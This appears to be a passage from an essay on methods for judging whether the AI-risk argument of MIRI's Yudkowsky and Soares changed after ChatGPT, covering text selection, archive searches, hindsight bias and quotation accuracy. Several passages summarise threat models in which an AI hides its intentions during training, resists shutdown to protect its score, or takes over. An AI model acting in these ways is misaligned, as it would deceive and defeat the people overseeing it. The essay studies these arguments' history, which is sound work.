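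Yudkowsky commented in the thread on 2 February 2026, but only to correct claims about his finances. He said a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice, in 2001 when he realised that alignment might need work, and in the early 2020s when he announced that the technical work would probably not be finished in time. He didn't mention the charge of after-the-fact explanation, and MIRI doesn't seem to have published a reply to the essay.

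The fullest answer came from a LessWrong user, S.K., who copied out the essay and commented on it passage by passage. S.K. thought the book's argument was easy to condense, and did it by chapter:

- Humanity's special power is its ability to develop intelligence.
- People don't understand the inside of an AI well enough to know why it does one thing and not another.
- A machine can steer the world more efficiently than humans can without having any human-like parts.
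- Training gives an AI goals that at best match what its trainers rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted.
- Those goals are hard to predict and won't fit with human flourishing, so the AI ends up in conflict with humanity and wins.

S.K.'s text is far easier to argue with than a parable, but Yudkowsky could disown any line of it, as he disowned parts of Shah's summary. S.K. also went outside the book to defend it. When Barnett and colleagues said that engineers make technologies safe by fixing each version's problems in the next, S.K. replied with events from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by other authors. S.K. answered the charge of explaining things afterwards by writing that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give to a powerful AI, which, even if true, is irrelevant to what Yudkowsky used to claim.

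### Six candidates

Barnett had looked for a representative text before. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023), posted on 15 December 2023, he asked the same forum for the best article, or set of articles, arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. He wanted to answer the whole community and knew that many members disagreed with Yudkowsky but accepted the basic argument. He considered Carlsmith's report but worried that an author whose estimate had started at 5% might not represent people with much higher estimates.

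Three days later Barnett was leaning towards two other texts, Ajeya Cotra's article on how the easiest path to powerful AI could end in a takeover, and a newer report by Carlsmith on AI systems that fake good behaviour during training. He thought researchers were still broadly comfortable endorsing both. He disagreed even more with Yudkowsky's 2022 post "A List of Lethalities", but preferred to leave it out because MIRI already had plenty of critics. Two years later he and his colleagues picked MIRI's book, by then the newest and most prominent statement of the argument. By his 2023 reasoning, though, refuting the book leaves much of the community's case unanswered.

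*Superintelligence* is the obvious early candidate. Bostrom brings the main argument together in a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, where he combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. He spends much of the book supporting these claims, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

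Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had posted a much shorter text, *AI risk, new executive summary*, on LessWrong by May 2014. Its six opening bullet points are that AI could someday exceed human intelligence, that it would then probably become extremely powerful, that it would be dangerous with most goals, that safe goals are very hard to program, that a dangerous AI would try to look safe in any controlled training setting, and that too few people are working on the problem. The fifth point is the reply about hidden intentions, written years before ChatGPT. Because Armstrong wrote it, it isn't evidence of what Yudkowsky or Soares thought, and its age doesn't make it any easier to test.

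Grace (2022) set out the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for holes in it. In her version, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. She published it on 31 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, so it is a useful record of how a well-connected researcher understood the argument before most people had used a chatbot. But she based the outline on "countless conversations" and some reading, and said that her post was not a literature review.

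Her outline also combines arguments from different periods. One reason it gives for expecting bad goals is Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile", so that leaving out a single element, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Another is that machine learning tends to produce goals other than the ones a system was trained on. Grace suspected that the first argument came from a time when people expected to write human values down. She pointed out that someone drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI that has learned from photographs of faces almost never does. So perhaps nobody held exactly the case she describes at any one time.

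Bales and colleagues wrote their review for other philosophers. They exclude deliberate misuse of AI and concentrate on systems that pursue goals of their own. They also ask readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not highly probable. That is a reasonable way to introduce the subject, but it makes the review a poor substitute for MIRI's argument, because MIRI's leaders think catastrophe is highly probable.

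| Text | Date | Purpose | Premises | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Make the scholarly case at length | Brought together in one chapter | Bostrom |
| *AI risk, new executive summary* | By May 2014 | Brief newcomers | Six bullet points | Armstrong |
| Carlsmith's report | 2021, with a higher estimate added in 2022 | Estimate a probability | Six, each with a number | Carlsmith |
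| Grace | August 2022 | Look for holes | Three, with reasons for each | Nobody, since she outlines other people's case |
| Bales and colleagues | 2024 | Review the debate | Two arguments, with objections | Nobody, since they review other people's arguments |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement | September 2025 | Persuade the public | No list | Yudkowsky and Soares |

People can also admire a text without endorsing its argument. Those who recommend *Superintelligence* may only mean that it is worth reading. A critic can hold them to one of its premises if they have said they accept that premise.

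### Clear texts and early texts

The texts with the clearest premises are mostly later ones, because their writers had years of argument to sort through. But a later summary can't show what anyone claimed earlier, and it can blur a distinction that matters in a dispute. Bales and colleagues, for example, compare a badly designed AI to the genies and golems of folklore, who grant wishes too literally. Citing Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 paper, they write that an AI might resemble these if its "motives or understanding of the world" differed slightly from ours. Critics of MIRI want to know whether its writers expected machines to misunderstand people or to understand them and not care. The word "or" covers both possibilities, so anyone who wants to know what Muehlhauser and Helm claimed has to read their paper.

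A reconstruction is better evidence if its author finished it before the dispute began. In January 2019, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo tried to convey the original argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made when they founded the field. He wrote it before ChatGPT was released, so he can't have adjusted it to fit. It is still only one reader's understanding of what the two had written, but a critic can use it to decide which claims to look for in the older texts.

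An early text by the right author is direct evidence that the author made a claim, but it may leave a lot out. Armstrong wrote only a bullet point and a few sentences about AI systems that hide their intentions. If he had cut that passage to save space, we couldn't have concluded that he had never thought of the idea.

An early text also doesn't show who thought of an idea first. Bouchard raised this point in February 2026 against people who credit MIRI with predicting that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. Researchers had already seen a program do this in 1998, when they trained it to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

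### How the choice can settle the verdict

In 2006 the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two forms of the straw man fallacy. In the familiar form, a critic distorts what an opponent said. In the other, which they called the weak man, the critic accurately reports a real opponent but picks the weakest one available, as if there were no better ones. Checking the quotations won't expose a weak man, because they are accurate. Aikin and John Casey later described an opposite fallacy, the iron man, in which someone improves a poor argument so much that its author gets credit for a case they never made.

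Attacking a weak text isn't a fallacy in itself. Barnett and colleagues were entitled to criticise a newly published book, and if they conclude only that the book makes a poor case, they haven't attacked a weak man. They would be attacking one if they concluded that other people worried about AI have no better arguments. The opening of their essay is about all their critics, which encourages readers to draw that broader conclusion.

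*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* treats "A List of Lethalities" as close to a model of a bad argument, and ignores long lists completely because a single argument is easier to examine. That is a sensible way to save time, but excluding a text for its format doesn't show that its claims are false. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* offers some protection against presenting a weak argument as typical, because it gives counterarguments to each argument and names people who have discussed it favourably. A critic can use it to check whether an argument has other supporters.

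The choice of text can decide a dispute about whether the AI risk argument has been revised. Suppose the question is whether the argument needs a sudden jump in ability. In Ngo's version of the founders' argument, an AI that passes human level becomes much more intelligent very quickly, before anyone can correct it. Grace allows for a rapid or gradual takeover. Carlsmith has no premise about speed, and Bales and colleagues treat the intelligence explosion as a separate argument that would make their first one more worrying. A critic who starts from Ngo's version will find that later writers have dropped a premise, while a defender who starts from Grace's will find nothing missing. Both will be relying on later versions of the argument instead of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 or Bostrom in 2014.

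Even one short text can seem to support different versions of the argument, depending on which passage is quoted. In the bullet points of *AI risk, new executive summary*, Armstrong wrote that an intelligent AI "would likely not interpret ambiguous goals in a safe way". Further down, he imagined a spam filter that becomes powerful and kills everyone to stop the spam. He noted that it might have "a perfect understanding" that its makers never meant this, and no motivation to respect what they meant. Someone who quotes only the first passage can say that he expected machines to misunderstand us, while someone who quotes only the second can say that he expected them to understand us and not care. The second passage explains how he meant the first, so a critic who accused Armstrong of inventing the distinction after 2022 would be wrong, but might be right about another author.

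A critic can avoid rigging the result by writing down the charge and a rule for choosing texts before looking for quotations. For the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, the rule might be to take the longest statement each of them published on the disputed point before November 2022 and compare it with the 2025 book. The critic should then repeat the comparison with the next-longest statement. If the verdict changes, two texts aren't enough to support it.

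## Collecting and dating what was written

Comparing two of an author's long statements can show that the long version of their argument changed, but it can't show that they never made a claim earlier, because the claim may be in a comment, a talk or a mailing-list message that nobody thought to compare. To support "they never said that", a critic has to search a corpus (a defined set of dated texts) in a way that someone who disagrees could repeat.

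### A search in climate science

People who doubt global warming sometimes say that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) tested this claim in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* by reviewing what scientists had published. In a conference abstract the same year, Peterson and colleagues explained that the claim matters because sceptics use it to accuse scientists of a "flip-flop". The sceptics' evidence was mostly journalism, above all a 1975 *Newsweek* article called "The cooling world".

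Peterson and colleagues said that a cooling consensus would appear in the record as many articles projecting cooling and none projecting warming. They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for "global temperature", "global warming", "global cooling" and some less direct terms. They covered 1965 to 1979 to include the years just before the supposed consensus. Then they followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the field. They admitted that this made the search more complete but harder to repeat exactly.

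They also excluded conference proceedings, though they included a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer-reviewed. They kept only papers about the next few decades or the next century. This limit matters because some scientists did predict an ice age, but over thousands of years and only if human activity didn't warm the planet first.

Papers counted even if they contained no forecast. Scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide and industrial aerosols (fine particles in the air) were both increasing, so papers that estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide went under warming, and those that estimated the cooling from aerosols went under cooling. The neutral category included papers that predicted no change, discussed both influences without saying which would be stronger, or concluded that too little was known to make a prediction.

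| | Papers, 1965 to 1979 | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Someone could dispute the sorting, since a calculation about doubled carbon dioxide isn't quite a prediction of warming. But a critic would have to exclude 37 of the 44 warming papers to make the two counts equal. Readers can check the sorting themselves because the article lists every paper by name with its category and citations.

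The list also lets readers follow individual scientists. In 1971, Stephen Schneider co-wrote the most cited of the cooling papers, which warned that a fourfold increase in aerosols might be enough to trigger an ice age. In 1975 he co-wrote one of the warming papers, which showed that the 1971 paper had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. Schneider therefore revised his position in print, but the field as a whole had never reached a consensus on cooling.

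### Doing the same with posts and threads

Suppose a critic says that before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky and Soares never wrote that a weak AI would hide its intentions. A search might go like this:

1. Fix the authors, the venues and a cut-off date before looking at anything. Here the authors are Yudkowsky and Soares, and the cut-off is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The venues should include comments, talks and social media as well as the blogs and papers. It is easy to start too late. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a message that Yudkowsky sent in 1999 to the Extropians mailing list, before he created SL4.
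2. List search terms in the vocabulary of the time. Bostrom's name for this idea, the "treacherous turn", dates from 2014, and "deceptive alignment" from 2019, so a search for those phrases will turn up nothing older. Plain words such as "pretend" or "trick" may do better.
3. Log each search when making it, with the date, the site, the terms, the number of results and how many of them someone read. The log should also list what nobody could search, such as private groups and deleted accounts.
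4. Record the passages that count against the charge as carefully as those that support it, and keep the unclear ones too.
5. Save the text as its author first published it and the text as it stands now, in separate files.

Vocabulary probably causes the most trouble. The same satirical post quotes the Singularity Institute's October 2000 introduction to its work. The institute asked whether "transhumans" would be "friendly to humanity", answered yes for its own design, and guessed that its AI would reach "transhumanity" around 2008 or 2010. The passage contains a forecast about superintelligence and a claim about alignment but uses neither word.

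Recording both sides is hard for anyone who already has an opinion. A commenter on that post pointed out that a community's members may remember its flashy successes and forget its misses, which makes an informal track record hard to trust. Critics can make the opposite mistake. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel listed past predictions to argue that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, and he called his own examples cherry-picked. After two commenters showed him a more favourable reading of one example, he wrote that he would add caveats to it or drop it. A researcher who uses a neutral category, like the one in the climate study, can put passages open to more than one reading there from the start.

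Some of the climate study's methods don't work here. Peterson and colleagues could count papers because they were asking about a whole field. If the charge is that one author never said something, a single clear passage refutes it, and a count shows only how much the author stressed the point. Counting posts across a group would also give a prolific blogger more weight than someone who wrote one careful report. Citations have no good equivalent either. Readers can upvote a forum post years after it appeared, so its score partly reflects what people think now.

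The climate researchers could use peer review to separate the scientific literature from magazine articles. Much of the AI risk argument first appeared in blog posts, so a critic can't leave those out. But a 10,000-word essay and an offhand comment are different kinds of evidence, and it is worth labeling each source by type. Two people should then sort the passages separately, using categories they wrote down beforehand, and it helps if they expect different answers.

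### Why memory is weak evidence

Collecting and dating texts takes days. Asking people what they remember is quicker, but their memories of what they predicted can shift toward what they believe happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates and to say which of the events had happened. They reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) that students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to events they believed hadn't.

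An AI researcher who remembers always expecting well-behaved chatbots may be making the same mistake, and so may a sceptic who remembers predicting slow progress.

People can also misremember what others said. In a comment on MIRI's December 2025 appeal for donations, Bouchard wrote that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was a likelier route to human-level AI than deep learning. (Symbolic AI uses explicit rules that programmers write for manipulating symbols, while deep learning uses large neural networks that learn from data.) Another commenter said this looked made up, and quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky denied that old-fashioned symbolic systems would produce general intelligence, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Bouchard stood by her memory and said the remark came from a Facebook group.

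Only the Facebook comments could settle the matter, because Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after the 2008 post. One participant asked Bouchard to find them, and said that such a remark would lower his opinion of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. On 18 January 2026, Bouchard reported that she had found her old exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, from around 2016 to 2018. She wrote that she had misremembered important details and that readers should treat her recollections as unreliable.

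She added this correction to her comments in at least three threads. In one of them, she had written that she remembered the exchange "so vividly" partly because she had taken part in it. Her dates had also varied, from 2015 or 2016 in one thread to 2017 in another. Few people would have bothered to correct old forum comments, and if she hadn't, the claim would still be there uncorrected for other critics to cite.

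Yudkowsky seems to have made a smaller slip about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Other people looked up the forecasts he had been recalling and found that the big jump in confidence, from about 20% to 90%, had followed an earlier match against Fan Hui. One of them thought the timing made little difference to Yudkowsky's argument. That may be right, but they could judge the difference only because someone had kept the forecasts.

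A survey from the time avoids relying on people's memories. Peterson and colleagues could cite one from 1977, in which 24 eminent climatologists tended to expect slight warming. Asking the same people in 2008 what they used to think would have produced much less reliable answers.

### Finding out whether a text has changed

A forum shows the date an author first posted something, even if the author has rewritten it since. Yudkowsky's post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is dated 2007 but now opens with a note he added in 2024. Even a scientific article can change slightly before publication. Skeptical Science's *What 1970s science said about global cooling*, written before the climate study was published, gives a count of 42 warming papers, while the printed article gives 44.

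Web archives are the best place to look for earlier versions. The Internet Archive stores dated copies of web pages, and the quotation from the Singularity Institute above comes from a copy it made on 17 October 2000. Such a copy proves that the text existed by that date, though the author may have written it much earlier. This method can't date pages the archive never copied. Wikis and preprint servers usually keep their own revision histories, which show what changed and when.

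If a text has no archived copy or revision history, early replies can help, because people who argue with a text tend to quote it. Soon after Collier published her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Max Harms of MIRI answered it in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Several of the passages he quoted have since changed.

| As quoted by Harms | In Collier's review online |
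|---|---|
| "an intelligence explosion is likely to occur" | "fast takeoff is likely to occur" |
| "the thing on the other side of FOOM" | "the superintelligence we'll have to deal with" |
| "load-bearing for everything that follows" | Gone |

Harms probably did not misquote her, because other long passages in his rebuttal match the current review word for word. A later commenter on the rebuttal also quoted the same sentence about FOOM, along with the paragraph after it, most of which Harms had left out. The commenter's quotation has a stray "1" where the review has a footnote, so the commenter almost certainly copied it from the review itself.

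In the current text, Collier mentions Yudkowsky's response to "an earlier version of this essay" but doesn't say what she changed or when. In a comment under the rebuttal, she wrote that she had gone with "the most extreme formulation" of her point about sudden jumps in ability, and that she now agreed it was inaccurate. The revision was therefore open, although a reader of the magazine would have to find that comment on another site to learn the details.

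Someone who had seen only the current review could wrongly accuse Harms of inventing quotations, and someone who had noticed the edits but not the comment could wrongly accuse Collier of revising it without saying so.

### What a fruitless search shows

If a critic searches carefully for a claim and finds nothing, how safely they can conclude that the author never made it depends on how many relevant passages there might be and how good the search was. If the author wrote *k* passages making the claim, and the search finds each independently with probability *r*, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *r*)^*k*.

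With *r* = 0.6, a search will miss a single passage 40% of the time, both of two passages 16% of the time, and all of three passages about 6% of the time.

These figures are the chance of finding nothing if the passages exist, but the critic wants to know how likely it is that they exist if the search found nothing. Suppose the critic initially thought the author was equally likely to have made the claim once or never. After the failed search, the chance that the passage exists is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the critic was instead choosing between three passages and none, the chance that they exist is about 6%. So a failed search is decent evidence that an author didn't make a claim repeatedly, but poor evidence that the author never made it.

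The formula underestimates the chance of missing every passage if the passages share a vocabulary. Someone who searches for "aligned" when the author always wrote "Friendly" will miss three passages as easily as one, so the chance of missing everything stays close to 40%. A new list of terms might help, especially one from somebody who was reading the author at the time, but running the same terms through a second search engine won't help much.

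A critic can estimate *r* by asking a defender of the author for ten relevant passages, keeping them from the person doing the search, and counting how many the search finds. If it finds six, the estimate is 0.6, but with only ten passages the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.85. If *r* is 0.3 and the author wrote three relevant passages, the search would miss all three about a third of the time.

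Two people can also search separately and compare their lists. Say the first finds six passages, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The first person found three of the second person's five, which again suggests that *r* is about 0.6 for the first search. Six passages would then be about 60% of the total, so there should be about ten, and the two people together have found eight. If both used similar terms, they will have overlooked the same passages, and the real total is higher.

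"They never said it" is almost always too strong. A critic can instead name the venues searched, the cutoff date and the search terms, and say that the search found no passage making the claim. A defender who disagrees can then simply cite one.

### Searching with language models

A language model can find a passage that shares no words with the query, which makes it useful for searching texts with outdated vocabulary. It can also return quotations that nobody wrote. In a test published in February 2025, BBC journalists checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% either differed from the original wording or didn't appear in the article.

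In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran a test closer to a critic's task. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, although a Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original in the first three results. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study of about 3,000 answers and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them.

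These tests used outdated models, so current error rates are probably lower. Whatever the rate, a critic can guard against invented quotations by searching the saved copy of the text for the exact words and discarding any quotation that isn't there. It also helps to have the model answer from the saved texts instead of from memory, since it may have learned what an author said in 2008 from a summary written in 2023.

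Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing to check. A model that reports no relevant passages has run one more search with an unknown *r*, and the critic can also test that search with the ten hidden passages.

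## Reading quotations in context

Searching the saved text for the exact words will catch an invented quotation. But even when the quotation is accurate, its author may not have been making the claim that a critic uses it to prove.

Medical researchers have measured how often writers misreport their sources. According to *Journal Watch*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. In these studies, a quotation is any statement that a writer backs with a reference, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. They estimated that 11.9% of quotations contained a major error, which roughly means that the source doesn't support the statement. About a sixth of the errors involved indirect references, where a writer cites someone who was citing someone else.

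A newer analysis for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, found that inaccurate quotation is still common in medicine and found no evidence of recent improvement. Schneider (2025), who studies quotation errors, links to a news story in *Science*. According to its headline, one in six papers mischaracterise work they cite. That figure comes from other research and is a share of papers rather than quotations, so it doesn't show a fall from 25%.

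Quotations in forum posts may be more or less accurate than those in medical papers. At the 2015 rate, someone who relied on ten quotations without opening the sources would have about a 72% chance of accepting at least one major error, if errors are independent.

### How an exact quotation misleads

The simplest way to misrepresent a text while quoting it accurately is to drop a condition. Suppose a researcher describes an AI that maximises a fixed score and then writes, "It will resist being switched off." A critic can quote that sentence exactly and offer a chatbot that doesn't maximise a fixed score as a counterexample. A reader can catch this by listing the conditions in the surrounding paragraphs and checking whether the counterexample meets them. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by borrowing a condition that the author attached to a different claim, so the reader also needs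 to check which claim each condition applies to.

People also mistake thought experiments for forecasts. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, but only for a model. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, which would come to about 9.5% over a century. The group made clear elsewhere in its report that nobody can estimate the risk robustly, but it also printed a full-page summary quotation that made the confusion worse. It published a correction after a blogger objected.

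A reader can tell whether a quotation is a forecast or a thought experiment by asking what would prove the author wrong. A forecast fails if the predicted event doesn't happen, while a thought experiment fails if the conclusion doesn't follow from the setup, or if the author said the setup resembled something real and it doesn't.

A remark can also mislead when the quotation leaves out the question it answers. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) told an audience at Google that "The AI system is its source code". He was answering journalists who worry that machines will spontaneously rebel. Quoted alone, the remark could suggest that he expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand and the AI to pursue them faithfully, but later in the talk he warned that a system trained as a black box could end up with goals that its developers never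 chose. A reader should find out what question the author was answering, then look for the same claim in the author's writing for other audiences. If the claim appears only once, the safest way to introduce it is with "replied that", the wording Yudkowsky asked his readers to use.

People on forums often quote someone else's sentence and add a word or two of approval. They may agree with the sentence, or they may only have enjoyed it. A reader should find out who wrote each sentence, then write down the least that the approving person must believe for the approval to be sincere. Attributing any further belief to that person requires other evidence.

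### Three mistakes that historians make

Quentin Skinner, who studies political thought, asked in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) how a historian should try to understand an old work. He accused his colleagues of several habits that he called mythologies. Critics and defenders of the AI risk argument share at least three of them.

One mistake is to build a doctrine out of scattered remarks. Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, made some remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars debated whether he believed in the separation of powers, a doctrine that nobody had formulated in his lifetime. A critic of MIRI does something similar by combining a story about a genie, a scene from a cartoon and a two-word reply into a theory that machines won't understand language. A defender does it by collecting passing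 mentions of an idea from ten years of posts and claiming that it was always the core of the argument.

Historians also impose coherence on authors. Skinner complained that they call John Locke a liberal because of views he held in his fifties and would have rejected in his thirties. Skinner points out that a person's thinking may be inconsistent. A defender who assumes that Yudkowsky has one system will reinterpret any old passage that doesn't fit it. A critic who assumes the same will treat two conflicting passages as proof of bad faith, although Yudkowsky may have held both views without noticing the conflict.

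The third mistake is to read later ideas into earlier texts. Writers who have blamed Rousseau for totalitarianism are describing what other people did with his work after his death, which can't be what he meant by it. A critic makes this mistake by reading a 2010 remark about machines that understand English as a prediction about chatbots. A defender makes it by finding "inner alignment" in every old comparison between AI and evolution. That term dates from 2019 and means getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained on.

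Still, an author can have an idea before it has a name. In his 2017 talk, Soares said that natural selection had optimised humans only for passing on their genes, yet they came to value love, beauty and good food, and they use birth control. He expected trained AI systems to diverge from their developers' aims in the same way. He would surely have recognised "inner alignment" as a name for that problem, but someone who had only remarked that evolution is a clumsy designer might not have.

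### The overflowing cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps going until it floods the workshop. Soares showed this scene at Google and said that, as fictional depictions of AI go, it was "pretty realistic". He asked his audience to imagine Mickey as a programmer who writes a scoring function that gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and a program that searches for actions with a high expected score.

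With that function, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that it is. Another bucket would guard against a leak and make the broom 99.95% sure, but would also flood the floor. Fetching the bucket raises the expected score by 0.0005, so the broom fetches it. In Soares's version, Mickey's real preferences include a penalty of 10 for a flood and a million for a death, so he would never want that bucket.

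Soares saw two difficulties in this. Mickey's function left out most of what Mickey cares about, and a goal that looks modest becomes open-ended once a machine tries to make success as likely as possible.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) uses the scene as evidence in a wider dispute about whether MIRI had said that human values would be hard to specify. Barnett described the broom as following instructions literally instead of doing what Mickey intended. He thought Soares was worried about both badly specified goals and AI systems that don't care what people want. GPT-4 generally does what people intend, and Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He concluded that MIRI should now think this part of the problem is easier.

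A commenter on Barnett's post went further, saying that MIRI had repeatedly claimed nobody could direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Rob Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the main write-ups that used the cauldron example, replied that it was a toy problem. Filling a bucket sounds easy, he said, but nobody could write down a simple formal description of a process that would predictably do it without serious side effects. He and his colleagues had hoped that someone would find this annoying enough to work out the mathematics. He added that Soares had included many qualifications in the talk, and he quoted several.

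MIRI's transcript does contain them, but not where the dispute needs them.

| What Soares claimed | The condition he attached |
|---|---|
| The broom will overfill the cauldron | It is "a generally intelligent system executing the above program" |
| Mickey won't be able to stop the broom | It is "sufficiently good at modeling" its environment |
| The system will try to prevent a shutdown | It is maximising its expected score and can tell that a shutdown would lower it |

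All the qualifications Bensinger quoted come from the part of the talk about switching the broom off. They are a fair answer to the commenter's remark about taking over the world, but they don't qualify the words "pretty realistic". The condition for the overflow is in the next sentence, and Barnett had quoted it himself in a note.

That condition helps Bensinger more than the ones he chose. "The above program" searches for whatever scores highest on a function that mentions only the cauldron. GPT-4 doesn't run that program, so its good behaviour doesn't show that the program would stop in time. Soares had based his talk on an earlier one by Yudkowsky, which MIRI transcribed as *AI Alignment*. In it, Yudkowsky limits his subject to AI systems "advanced beyond the present day" that pursue their programmed goals with good enough decisions to be worth worrying about. GPT-4 is well beyond anything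 that existed in 2016, so it meets the first half of this condition, but it might not meet the second.

Barnett's word "instructions" also obscures a difference, because Mickey never asks the broom for anything in English. In a note to the transcript, Soares considers the suggestion that a vague request in English would be enough, since a superhuman AI would probably understand it. He answers that this confuses a system's model of the world with its objective, because a system could learn a great deal about human concepts and use that knowledge to pursue the same objective as before. Barnett gave what he called the full quotation of the passage, but he left out this note.

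Barnett's quotation also ends one sentence too early. He used the passage to show that Soares thought both parts of the system needed work, and it does show that. But in the next sentence, Soares says that what he regards as "the most neglected, tractable, and important safety problems" are in the part that searches for actions.

Much of Barnett's reading still holds. Soares called the missing terms in Mickey's function "the first difficulty", and he said the serious question was how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". It is therefore unfair to describe the talk as being only about whether an AI will care. Soares also called the scene realistic, which he didn't need to do if he was only setting a puzzle. By using that word, he suggested that a powerful AI might really work like the broom.

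The commenter made roughly this point in reply to Bensinger, saying that many of the qualifications reflected MIRI's picture of a general AI as a maximiser of expected utility. If general AI works differently, the broom can be a poor guide to it even if Soares's reasoning about the broom is correct. But his words don't support the stronger charge that he expected any AI capable of filling a cauldron to flood the room.

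### "Well said"

In the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a graduate student in mathematics complained in August 2010 that Yudkowsky's grander statements were putting people off the whole subject. A sceptic commented that they could imagine a machine someday understanding a sentence in English, but not a superintelligence controlling Earth's destiny. Another commenter replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky quoted this and replied, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline."

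So Yudkowsky didn't write the sentence, and its author took both abilities from the sceptic. The author went on to say that "EY makes a similar point", so a reader can tell that it wasn't Yudkowsky even from a copy without usernames. When Barnett cited the exchange, he introduced it as a comment by Yudkowsky and formatted the sentence as a quotation within that comment. Anyone who copies the passage as plain text may lose the formatting, and Yudkowsky will then seem to be praising his own sentence.

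The original commenter explained that English and world control were close in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Computers had needed only a few decades to go from playing a legal game of chess to beating several grandmasters at once, and the commenter doubted that the step from English to controlling the Earth would take that long.

Yudkowsky called the sentence a tagline, which shows that he liked the phrasing, but he is unlikely to have wanted to remember a slogan he thought was false. At a minimum, he agreed that the two abilities are close in difficulty and that understanding English is the easier one. This suggests that he expected machines to understand English first and become superintelligent fairly soon afterwards. The limit of a few decades came from the other commenter, and Yudkowsky didn't quote it.

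In 2023 Barnett offered the exchange as "some support" for someone else's stronger claim. According to that claim, Yudkowsky used to think a major part of the problem was that AI wouldn't understand human concepts and preferences until after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before.

The exchange gives a little support to "slightly before" as the timing and counts against "after", since people usually manage the easier thing first. It doesn't support the idea that late understanding was a major part of the problem. Bensinger objected to this inference, saying that a remark can be consistent with a claim without supporting it. Barnett answered that if Yudkowsky expected machines to learn language very late, this might explain why he wrote about genies that grant wishes disastrously. That is possible, but the evidence for it would have to come from the genie stories.

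Another participant argued that Yudkowsky's prediction hadn't failed, because superintelligence could still arrive within a few decades of machines that understand English. That seems right, and it also shows that Yudkowsky's two words of praise committed him to little.

### Three witnesses to what an author meant

The surrounding text is usually the best evidence of what a quotation means, because the author wrote it for the same readers at the same time, before the dispute began. Readers can also use it to test what the author or a colleague says later. For example, Bensinger says the cauldron was a toy problem about missing mathematics, and the surrounding text supports this because Soares goes on to try some mathematics.

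He looked for a way to combine two scoring functions, one for filling the cauldron and one for being suspended. An operator should be able to switch between them with a button. The system should have no incentive to control which function is active, but it should have an incentive not to break the button by accident. One attempt adds a constant to the score for being suspended:

$$\theta = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a]$$

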